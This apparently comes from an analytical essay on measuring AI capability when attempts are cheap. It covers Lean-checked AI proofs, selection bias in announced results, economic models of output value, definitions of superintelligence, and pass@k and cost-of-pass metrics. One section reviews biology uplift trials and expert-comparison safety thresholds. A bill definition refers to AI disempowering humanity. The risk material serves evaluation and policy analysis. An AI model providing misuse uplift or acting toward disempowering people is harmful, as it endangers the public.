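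Gary Marcus complains in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that outsiders know nothing about the failure rate or the procedure. He is wrong about the overall failure rate, because OpenAI published the number of problems it attempted. His complaint about the procedure is much fairer, since only ten proofs came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. It also matters how the model failed on the other 3,600 or so problems. If it reported that it had found no proof, the failures used only computing time, but if it wrote thousands of convincing but wrong proofs, somebody had to separate the correct proofs from them.

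### A problem named in advance

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, so no AI company could have picked it to suit its model. An AI-assisted proof settled it in November 2026. That month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. These proofs would be just as valid if the systems had failed a million times first, but the failures would show how much work each proof took and whether to expect another one soon.

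A solution means more when many people have tried the problem and failed, because their failures are good evidence that it is hard for people. Willison quotes Jake Boggan, who spent thousands of hours, on and off over 24 years, on Barnette's conjecture, a graph theory problem that OpenAI's release lists as problem 180.

Solving the Riemann hypothesis is a much stricter milestone than solving any famous open problem. Suppose a company tries 500 famous problems and has a 1 percent chance of solving each. On average it will solve five, and it has a more than 99 percent chance of solving at least one. If it announces only the ones it solved, they will look like milestones chosen in advance, but the announcement is a count of successes with the failures left out. The theorems are still true, but they are weak evidence that the system could solve a problem somebody else picked.

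Solving one famous problem also shows little about what else a system can solve, and a laboratory may have made an exceptional effort on that problem. OpenAI says it obtained its result on the zeta function outside its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it used far more than three hours of computation.

A fixed list chosen by outsiders solves some of these difficulties. For a challenge called First Proof, leading experts supplied ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running a model on all ten, so the denominator was ten however many it solved. But ten problems give only a very rough success rate. If a system solves five, its true rate on problems like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent.

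Longer lists eventually run out. About twenty years ago, the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk compiled a list of 100 known theorems to formalise, which means writing a proof in code that a computer can check. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), Anthropic completed the list in September 2026 with Fermat's Last Theorem, so the score can't rise any further.

### Why a checked proof needs no jury

A large volume of output is easier to handle in mathematics than in fiction, mainly because checking it takes little effort. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI writes both a theorem and its proof, and the computer then verifies every step. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, explains that verification depends on a small trusted core, the kernel, and that other programs can check the same proof independently.

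In an earlier example, one draft in 1,000 was good and the judge was right 90 percent of the time, so nearly everything the judge accepted was bad. Suppose instead that a computer checks proofs, accepting every correct one and only one in a billion wrong ones. If one proof in 1,000 is correct, only about one accepted proof in a million will be wrong. A laboratory can then generate as many wrong proofs as it likes, because the computer discards almost all of them before a mathematician has to read them.

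People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easily the two can differ. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Xena's example uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution and the statement is false. Lean would reject any proof of it but accept a disproof. Such errors probably matter more when a system tries thousands of problems, because an accidentally false or trivial version of a problem is likely to be the easiest one to settle.

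About 45 percent of the 722 papers came with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code and finds that for around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Xena adds that people had not yet finished the necessary checks on many of the other papers, though there was no reason to expect those papers to fail.

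How much work the check takes depends on the definitions. The paper on the zeta function is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues report that its Lean statement takes nine lines and uses a definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, a library that human experts have vetted. A reviewer who trusts Mathlib can read just those nine lines. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formalised, is much harder to check. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

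Checking a formal proof can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came to 13 million lines, and Xena's author ran out of memory trying to verify it, then succeeded on a 96-core machine lent by Anthropic. These demands are small compared with asking specialists to read everything, but they are a reason to be careful with the libraries. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are optimistic about AI but warn that formalising everything as fast as possible would probably do lasting damage.

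### Experiments have no such checker

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 drugs, of which ten work. In a trial, a working drug passes 80 percent of the time and a useless one passes 5 percent of the time, both conventional figures. About eight working drugs and 50 useless ones will pass, so only 14 percent of the drugs that pass will work. Testing those drugs a second time raises the share to 72 percent, but each round of trials takes patients, money and perhaps years. If the AI had instead written 1,000 proofs, of which ten were right, the proof checker Lean could identify the ten using only computer time, perhaps an afternoon.

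An experimental claim is weaker when many other attempts failed. A positive result from the only drug a laboratory tested is much better evidence than the same result from the best performer of 1,000, which may have done well by chance. A reader who sees only the published trial can't tell which of these happened.

Peer review and citation don't reliably correct such errors. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* describes a May 2025 study that reported large positive effects on students' performance. Other papers cited it hundreds of times before the publisher retracted it over the reliability of its findings. No program run on the manuscript could have shown whether ChatGPT helped the students.

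### More papers and better prose

Outside mathematics, people often count papers instead. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied about two million preprints posted to arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024. They used a detector to estimate, from the wording, which abstracts a language model had helped to write. They assumed that an author started using a language model with their first flagged paper, then compared that author's output with that of authors who had not started using one.

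Adopters then posted about a third more papers on arXiv and over 50 percent more on the other two sites. The gains were largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, perhaps because writing in English had been holding them back. Authors chose when to adopt, and someone with several projects nearly finished has more reason to start using a writing tool, so the models may not have caused the whole increase. The detector would also miss a paper whose author used AI for the analysis but wrote the abstract unaided.

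Among papers that showed no sign of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a journal, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to be. Skimming for good prose used to give editors a quick and somewhat informative way to filter papers. A language model polishes weak papers as much as strong ones, so this filter now lets weak papers through, at a time when editors have more papers to read.

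The data end in mid-2024, when the models were far weaker than they are now. The volume of papers has since become enough of a concern that Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) put arXiv's "preprint cap" in its headline that October. A cap may well protect reviewers, but it also makes the number of papers a worse measure of productivity, because researchers who reach the limit can't raise their count by doing more work.

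OpenAI's manuscripts show that a badly written paper can contain an important result. One of them gives a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She said the paper was so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help, and that its citations were often irrelevant. A journal editor who judged it by its first few pages might have rejected one of the most important results in the field.

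### "Nobel-caliber" when discoveries are frequent

A prize is meant to pick out the few results that matter most, which is why the bet between Marcus and Brundage includes "Nobel-caliber" discoveries. But at most six discoveries can win a Nobel Prize in the sciences each year, however many deserve to, because there are three prizes and each can reward at most two pieces of work and three people.

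Suppose AI systems begin to make 600 discoveries a year, each as important as a typical Nobel-winning discovery from the 1990s. All 600 are "Nobel-caliber" if the term means as important as those earlier winners, but at most six are if it means good enough to win this year. By the second meaning, the standard has become a hundred times more selective. The two meanings covered nearly the same discoveries when important discoveries were rare, but they may already differ in mathematics. Leech and colleagues judge that at least three results in OpenAI's release are at Fields Medal level, and the International Mathematical Union awards at most four of those medals every four years.

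The first meaning is better for measuring AI, because a discovery's standing doesn't fall when someone makes another. But a panel would have to compare, say, a new battery chemistry with the winners from the 1990s, and it would know much more about the older discoveries.

Nobel committees usually wait years before recognizing a discovery. Peter Higgs and François Englert proposed the mechanism behind the Higgs boson in 1964 and shared the physics prize in 2013, a year after experimenters announced the particle. The wait for AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was only four years, from 2020 to 2024. Waiting also gives other laboratories time to find mistakes. Johannes Fibiger received the 1926 medicine prize for reporting that a parasitic worm caused cancer in rats, but later researchers found that it didn't. Judges who have to decide at the end of 2027 whether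 a discovery from that year is Nobel-caliber can't wait for later experiments to confirm it or for other laboratories to check it.

Many scientists would go further and say that a result's importance becomes clear only through later use. Aaronson takes a similar view of OpenAI's results. He knows of no direct practical implications, and when he wrote, hardly any human had understood any of the proofs. But he has no doubt that mathematicians who did understand the new ideas would find further uses for them, including practical ones. On this view, a count of 372 solved problems measures how much material is available for later work, and nobody can yet tell how much of it people will use.

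That is probably right for a result that nobody was waiting for, but too strong for the most famous problems. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, so a proof of it immediately established them all. The Unique Games Conjecture had a similar standing, although Moshkovitz noticed that OpenAI's model had also proved the main applications without needing the conjecture.

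Later use is also hard to measure by counting citations. Leech and colleagues mention that four other papers in the release cite the result on the zeta function, but the same model wrote all five papers and could write another hundred that cite it. A follow-up from outside OpenAI appeared within days. That is better evidence that the result is useful, though an AI system can now also produce a follow-up for a few hundred dollars.

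## When does the best output matter, and when the total?

The effect of many outputs can depend on the best of them, on their sum or on the weakest, and the same system can do very well by one of these measures and badly by another. Mathematicians needed only one correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and centuries of failed attempts did not make that proof less valuable. A company that answers customers' letters benefits from every adequate reply. If a programmer builds an application from a hundred modules, one faulty module may stop it from running.

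Take three imaginary systems. The quality of each one's outputs follows a bell curve, so the expected best of 1,000 outputs lies 3.24 standard deviations above the mean and the expected weakest lies equally far below it:

| System | Outputs | Mean | Spread | Best | Total | Weakest of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 1,000 | 50 | 15 | 98.6 | 50,000 | 1.4 |
| Steady | 1,000 | 60 | 5 | 76.2 | 60,000 | 43.8 |
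| Prolific | 10,000 | 40 | 8 | 70.8 | 400,000 | 14.1 |

A drug company looking for one outstanding molecule should choose Erratic. An entertainment company that fills a streaming service with light programmes may get the most from Prolific, even though its average output is the worst of the three. Steady is the only sensible choice for parts that all have to work. Ranking the three by prizes or percentiles would put Erratic first in every case.

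### Superstars

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in "The Economics of Superstars" (1981) how small differences in talent can lead to much larger differences in income. A recording costs about the same to make whether a thousand people hear it or ten million. If listeners can have a slightly better singer for the same price, most will choose her. If a million listeners pay a dollar each and 90 percent of them choose a singer who is 1 percent better than her rival, she earns nine times as much as the rival does.

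Readers of Rosen often add the further condition that several mediocre performances can't replace one outstanding performance. Perri (2014), in *Substitution and superstars*, points out that Rosen's formal model doesn't need it. In the model, total earnings rise steeply with talent because more talented people produce more. The best output might therefore matter most either because lesser outputs can't replace it or because everyone can use it at once. Both reasons apply to a drug formula, but not very strongly to haircuts, since most customers are happy with an ordinary barber and the best barber in a city can cut only so many people's hair.

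Economists also disagree about whether superstars are better. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005) describes Rosen's view that stars are more talented than other artists, though differences in success far exceed differences in talent. Adler had argued in 1985 that stars could emerge among equally talented artists, because people enjoy an artist more when they know the work and can discuss it with others. They therefore gather around whoever is already well known, and luck can decide who that is. If Adler is right even some of the time, a bestseller is weaker evidence of quality than it looks. The argument doesn't apply to proofs, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on its popularity.

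### One weak part

The O-ring model takes its name from the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, models production as a set of tasks in which a mistake in any one can spoil the product. Leaving out capital and the number of workers, the idea is

expected output = B · q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ

where B is the value of a product made without mistakes and each q is the share of that value that survives one task on average. If a product needs 100 tasks and every q is 0.95, the expected output is 0.6 percent of B. At 0.99 it is 37 percent, and at 0.999 it is 90 percent. On any single task, the difference between 99 and 99.9 percent is hard to notice, but over 100 tasks it multiplies output by about two and a half.

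Kremer concludes that firms will put their most reliable workers together. Suppose a product requires two tasks and there are four workers, two with a q of 0.9 and two with a q of 0.5. Pairing workers with the same q gives 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 products' worth of value, while mixed pairs give 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. Wages also rise steeply with skill in the model, because a careful worker protects the value of everyone else's work.

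The encyclopedia article *O-Ring Theory* explains that the model assumes a firm can't replace one high-skill worker with several low-skill ones. Repeated attempts weaken this assumption if somebody can tell a good part from a bad one. Suppose a system gets each of 100 parts right 95 percent of the time, makes three attempts at each part, and has a perfect test for choosing among them. All three attempts at a part fail only once in 8,000 times, so the finished product works 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent with one attempt per part. Without a test, whoever assembles the product has to guess which attempt to use.

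Testing or review can limit how much work gets finished, so extra routine code adds to the total only while reviewers can keep up. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an Ars Technica report on a study of AI coding agents, which found that the agents produced more code but not more finished software because people still had to review it. If a team writes 100 changes a week and can review 120, an AI that writes 1,000 raises the number released by only 20.

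### Where one result outweighs a million

Rarity benchmarks make the most sense where a handful of results provide nearly all the value. A million routine medical papers would not have replaced the smallpox vaccine, and someone who tracked only the volume or average quality of medical research would have had little reason to notice the vaccine. If a generator's outputs vary little in quality, producing more of them won't yield an outstanding one.

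The tail has to be extremely heavy before the best result outweighs all the others combined. Suppose a million outputs are each worth at least 1 and follow the Pareto tail described earlier, in which the share of outputs above x is x^(−β). At β = 2, already a heavy tail, the outputs are worth about 2 million in total and the best is worth about 1,800 on average, less than a thousandth of the total. When β is below 1, the total averages about 1/(1−β) times the best. At β = 0.5, the total averages twice the best, and the best is typically worth about half a million times as much as a million median outputs combined.

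It is hard to know how many fields have tails that heavy. But in some fields the case for looking at the best output is simpler, because most outputs are worthless. A million drugs that don't work cure no one. The same is true of harm, since one successful attack can do more damage than any number of failed ones. Safety testers therefore have good reason to care about the most a system can do, not just its typical answer.

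Somebody still has to find the best result, which is much harder for drugs than for proofs. Each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative (Zitnik, 2026, *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*). Suppose that a system proposes 1,000 drugs and a laboratory can test only ten of them, chosen at random. The best of the 1,000 lies 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, but the best of the ten only 1.54. A system that can design the best drug in the world may therefore have little effect on medicine until laboratories can test its proposals faster or choose among them better.

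### Effects that come before the rank

The opposite mistake is to wait for AI to match the best people when it can already have large effects through volume. Suppose a skilled fraudster writes to 1,000 people a year and deceives one in 50, or 20 people. A system that writes to ten million and deceives only one in 5,000 still deceives 2,000. A test of persuasive skill would rank the system far below the fraudster and would not show how much damage it could do.

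AI research may be a more important example. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recently estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it did historically, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. At that pace, one year brings as much progress as about 20 months did before.

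This happened before AI reached the forecasters' threshold for a "superhuman AI researcher", which they define roughly as when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. When they adjusted their model to match the 1.7-fold acceleration, it typically put AI's "research taste", its judgment about which research to pursue, at the level of a median researcher in September 2026. A regulator waiting for AI to surpass the best researchers would have missed the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the forecasters' most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speed-up by November.

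The 1.7 figure is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere between 1.3-fold and threefold. The AI models had also become much better at the work as well as cheaper to run in large numbers, so volume explains only part of the speed-up. But if the model is right, AI had the median researcher's level of taste, which suggests that it didn't need to choose research better than the best people before it changed the pace of the field.

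### Superintelligence by rank or by quantity

Some definitions of very capable AI include quantity. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) define the "superhuman coder" that appears in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The company that builds it must be able to use 5 percent of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. On average, each agent must finish coding tasks in AI research, including those in any human researcher's specialty, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition covers carrying out experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

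For a company with 300 research engineers, that means 9,000 agents, each finishing in 16 minutes what takes the best engineer a working day. Together they would do as much coding as 270,000 copies of the best engineer, if the work could be divided that finely. An AI that could do everything the best engineer can, but only at human speed and cost, would not qualify.

The quantity requirement noticeably changed the forecast. In one of their two methods, Lifland and Jurkovic added up the time needed to close a series of gaps between doing well on a benchmark and being a superhuman coder. The last named gap was making the agents cheap and fast enough. At the 2024 rate of progress, their median estimates for closing it were 6.9 and 6 months, while professional forecasters estimated 13.5 months. So AI might do the work as well as people for roughly six months to a year before it met the definition.

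The forecasters have since adopted a definition without fixed multiples. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define an "Automated Coder" as an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. This compares the total value of the AI's coding with the total value of the engineers, so skill, speed and number all count. Their preferred forecasting method starts from how much AI speeds up engineers. They estimate how long that speed-up minus one takes to double, then extrapolate. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast now, the next three doublings would raise that to 2, 3 and 5 times.

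Anthropic's idea of "powerful AI" also combines high capability with large numbers. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the system's intelligence with that of Nobel Prize winners and imagines millions of copies. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that his description sets a high bar for capability and includes running many copies at high speed.

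Quantity is even more central to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of collective superintelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he describes it as a system of many lesser minds whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any existing system in many general fields. None of its members has to outperform a talented human. He distinguishes it from speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind can do but much faster, and quality superintelligence, which is far cleverer than any person. Bostrom thinks a collective superintelligence would be strongest on problems that its members can split into parts, solve in parallel and check separately. It would be much less suited to a problem that needs one mind to grasp a whole difficult idea at once.

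Other definitions use rank alone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also forecast "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and gave it a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Two imaginary systems show how much the choice of definition matters. The first is better than every expert at everything, but its owner can afford to run only one copy, at human speed. The second is as good as a middling professional and runs as ten million copies. Only the first counts as Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The second might count as a collective superintelligence if its copies could coordinate their work, and it would almost certainly change the economy more. Neither is a superhuman coder, because the first has too few copies and the second is too slow.

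Legislators have to make the same choice. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. When Sanders announced it, they had not yet released the full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The official summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions, and an AI system has to meet only one of them:

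- The system shows, or someone could easily modify it to show, capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks.
- The system is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The first definition refers to "human" performance without saying which humans, and it specifies no percentile, number of tasks or number of copies. If "human" means an ordinary adult, the definition would cover both the genius and the ten million professionals, and perhaps some systems already on sale. If it means the best human, it would leave out the professionals. This ambiguity is serious because the penalties include up to 20 years in prison. The second definition is based on what a system could do rather than how it ranks, so it could cover danger that comes from the number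 of copies. A court would still have to decide whether ten million cooperating copies are one system.

### Beating 94 percent of virologists

Safety testers have often compared AI systems with experts because expertise used to be a barrier to serious misuse. The Virology Capabilities Test of 2025 consists of difficult questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to a METR (2026) article by one of the researchers behind a later trial.

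That result is norm-referenced, so it doesn't show how many questions o3 got right. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only the 107 questions that don't need images, and it gives the experts' score on those as 21.1 percent. A model could therefore beat most experts and still get most of the answers wrong. The report also describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

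Uplift is how much better people perform with an AI system than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured it in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025. Participants worked on five tasks over eight weeks, without guidance, and could attempt each as often as they liked.

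Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks, which was not a significant difference. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 percent.

The result doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

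A count of completed steps includes partial progress, but the chance of finishing all three core tasks is limited by the hardest one. If a novice has an 80 percent chance on each of two tasks and a 5 percent chance on the third, perfect advice on the two easier tasks would raise the chance of finishing all three from 3.2 percent to only 5 percent. An AI can know more than nearly every expert and still make little difference to the final result if it doesn't help with the hardest task.

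The trial also measured people's ability to use the models. Experts write the questions in knowledge tests, using the right technical terms, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. On the one task where Hong and colleagues could check, participants who used the models more did no better. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

AI made a much larger difference on tasks that people can do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had answered, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so a model's own score can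 overstate what its users will achieve.

Other trials have had mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials including two from 2024 that found no significant uplift and a later one that reported a 2.53-fold uplift for Claude Opus 4. The trials used different tasks, participants and models, so their results don't form a trend.

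A model's rank against experts doesn't determine how much uplift it provides. A model that outperforms 94 percent of experts provides no uplift if its users can't apply its answers or could have found them online. A model that most experts would beat could still provide a lot of uplift to someone who knows nothing about the subject and has no expert to ask. For safety thresholds, comparing models with experts was most useful when the models scored lower. METR explains that companies could once point to below-expert scores to help rule out serious risk, but models now beat experts on most of these tests. A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but it can't help rule out serious risk as a low score could.

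Uplift is closer to what a safety threshold is meant to limit, but it isn't the same as risk. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. Presumably they expected other obstacles to remain.

The number of people who try also matters. If n people each have an independent chance p of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one succeeds is

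1 − (1−p)ⁿ

If each person independently has a 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 percent for 100 people and 63 percent for 1,000. An uplift trial can help estimate how AI changes each person's chance, but it doesn't measure how many people will try. A trial with novices also provides little evidence about what a team of experts could do with the same model, and METR expects studies of expert teams to be much harder to run.

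Companies released four new frontier models during the trial, and models have improved a great deal since. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed participants' conversations with the models and found that bad advice caused some of the failures that others had blamed on a lack of hands-on skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. A new trial could therefore find greater uplift, and the 2025 result is weak evidence that models used in December 2026 help novices as little.

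## Which measures hold up when attempts are nearly free?

Because uplift trials take months, most testers have AI systems attempt tasks alone. When attempts cost almost nothing, a score from such a test means little unless it is reported with the number of attempts and the total spent on them. Several measures now include one or both in the score.

### One attempt, any attempt and every attempt

Let p be the single-attempt success rate. If attempts are independent, a system that makes k of them has these chances:

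- at least one success: 1 − (1−p)^k
- success every time: p^k

A system that is right 30 percent of the time will get at least one of ten attempts right about 97 percent of the time, and all ten right about 0.0006 percent of the time. A company could truthfully advertise any of the three figures.

| One attempt | At least one of ten | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 0.00000001% |
| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
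| 90% | over 99.99% | 35% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 90% |

The right figure to use depends on who deals with the failures. If a program can check the answers, as Lean checks proofs, wrong attempts waste only computing time, so the 97 percent figure applies. For someone who asks once and acts on the answer, the 30 percent figure applies. A hospital that lets a system calculate ten patients' doses needs all ten to be right.

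The rate of success on at least one of k attempts can get close to 100 percent just because the tester chose a large k. METR's July 2026 review of capability measures quotes earlier research in which AlphaCode's accuracy rose from close to zero on the first try to over 15 percent with 1,000 retries and over 30 percent with a million. The informatics olympiad fixes k at 50 submissions, but most benchmarks don't fix it.

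The chance of succeeding on every attempt stays near zero until a system is quite reliable, and then it separates systems that look the same on the other measure. For this range, METR also describes the scale −log₁₀(1−p), where p is the success rate. It counts the "nines" of reliability, giving 1 for 90 percent, 2 for 99 percent and 3 for 99.9 percent.

The formulas can be badly wrong when attempts aren't independent. Suppose two systems each average 30 percent on 1,000 tasks. The first always solves the same 300 tasks and never the others, while the second has a 30 percent chance of solving any task on each attempt. Given ten attempts per task, the first system still solves 300 tasks, but the second solves about 972 at least once. The first gets all ten attempts right on 300 tasks, while the second probably does so on none.

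Telling these systems apart requires repeated runs, which are expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of running HELM, a 2022 benchmark, on 30 models at roughly $100,000, so ten full runs would cost about $1 million.

All three figures can be calculated without a reference population, but they require tasks that somebody can mark. They are also vulnerable to contamination, where a model has seen the answers in training. A model that has memorised an answer may get it right ten times out of ten, which looks like perfect reliability. For open-ended work, ten attempts may be ten versions of one idea, so k should count only distinct outputs.

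### What an accepted output costs

Suppose each attempt costs c to generate and r to review, and reviewers accept a share p of the attempts. Getting one acceptance takes 1/p attempts on average, so

cost per accepted output = (c + r)/p

Suppose a publisher pays $5 to generate a draft of a novel and $50 to have someone assess it, and accepts one draft in 500 (p = 0.002). Each accepted novel then costs $55/0.002 = $27,500. If generation becomes free, the cost falls only to $25,000, because the publisher still pays for 500 assessments. The writers in the imitation experiment would also have earned $25,000 for a manuscript of 100,000 words.

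Halving the review cost would save $12,500 per novel, five times as much as making generation free would save. But $50 pays for perhaps an hour or two of reading, so the assessor would see only the opening chapters. If a full reading cost $300, each accepted novel would cost $152,500.

The formula gives an average, but there is a 37 percent chance that none of 500 drafts would be acceptable. To have a 95 percent chance of at least one acceptable novel, the publisher would need about 1,500 drafts, at a cost of about $82,000.

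A cheap filter lowers the total cost much more than cheap drafts do. If a program costs ten cents per draft, passes every acceptable draft and rejects 95 percent of the others, the assessor reads about 26 drafts for each accepted novel instead of 500, and the total cost drops to about $3,850. Generation accounts for $2,500 of that, so making it free would then lower the total substantially. Mathematics already has such a filter wherever a computer can check the proof.

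The same formula gives the break-even point for using AI. Let h be what a person charges for the job. If the publisher tries one AI draft and hires the person only if the reviewer rejects it, the average cost is c + r + (1−p)h. This is less than h only if h is more than (c + r)/p, or $27,500 in the example. METR notes that GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks, has cost measures of this kind, which include expert review and having a person redo bad results.

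Cost per accepted output depends on the reviewers' wages and standards. A tired reviewer who starts accepting weak drafts will make the system look cheaper. The formula also leaves out the damage caused by bad work that reviewers accept. An acceptance is most informative when it comes from someone who will use the work.

### Cost-of-pass

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to benchmarks by dividing the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. A model that costs two cents per attempt and solves a problem 40 percent of the time has a cost-of-pass of five cents on that problem.

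For each problem, they then take the lowest cost among the models and a qualified human expert, and call it the frontier cost-of-pass. If no model can solve a problem that an expert solves for $30, the frontier is $30. A new model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten would lower it to $10, while one that costs $4 per attempt with the same success rate would leave it at $30.

Erol and colleagues find that small models did most to lower costs on basic tasks, while complex problems needed reasoning models. They also find that common ways of using more computation per answer usually raise the cost-of-pass, the expected cost of getting a right answer. For example, if each attempt is right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote of five attempts is right about 68 percent of the time. Five attempts cost five times as much as one, so the cost of a right answer rises from 1.7 to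 7.3 times the price of one attempt.

Cost-of-pass works well on benchmarks because the answer key makes review free. Outside benchmarks, it can be very misleading. In the publishing example, cost-of-pass would be $5/0.002 = $2,500, an eleventh of what the publisher pays.

The frontier version also reintroduces scarcity, because experts with rare skills charge more. A model can therefore appear to save more money on a task just because few people can do it. That savings figure is reasonable for someone deciding whether to hire the expert, but it is a weak guide to how difficult the task is.

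### Performance at different budgets

A curve of performance against budget shows how a system's score changes as it gets more attempts or more time to think. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the abstract of a conference talk, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argues that "single-number benchmarks obscure both capability and safety-relevant trends". He proposes evaluating models with such curves and updating companies' safety frameworks to account for realistic use with large computing budgets.

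Two imaginary systems show what a single number can hide:

| Budget per task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | 45% |
| $10 | 35% | 50% |
| $100 | 50% | 52% |
| $1,000 | 65% | 52% |

System B is the obvious choice for anyone spending up to $100 a task. But a safety tester who stopped at $100 would conclude the two systems are about equally capable and would miss what a well-funded user could do with System A.

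People disagree about how far measured performance keeps rising as models use more attempts or tokens. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* describes results from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended research engineering tasks. The line "never quite ends up bending" as the testers collected more data, though they had expected the models to level off. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that each extra token brings a smaller gain and that performance eventually plateaus.

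Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of axis. System A gains 15 points with every tenfold increase in budget, so its results form a straight line on a logarithmic budget axis. But the first 15 points cost $9 and the last 15 cost $900, so returns per dollar fall a hundredfold. Both descriptions are accurate, and the remaining dispute is whether the line flattens at budgets that someone might pay. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* shows how a logarithmic axis can mislead. On a chart of ARC-AGI results, o3 seemed far better than o1, but OpenAI had never tested the two at the same cost.

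How well a system selects among its attempts may determine when more attempts stop improving its results much. Research quoted by METR found that the share of problems with at least one right answer kept rising as the number of attempts grew about 10,000-fold. Without an automatic checker, selecting answers by voting or with learned judges improved little after several hundred attempts.

A performance curve needs no human reference group, but a tester can add one by plotting people's results on the same chart. METR defines the expenditure horizon as the largest budget at which an AI agent does at least as well as a person given the same money. An agent might win when each has $500 and lose when each has $5,000, because people tend to make better use of a long project. If agents win at every budget, there is no horizon to report.

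### The price of a fixed score

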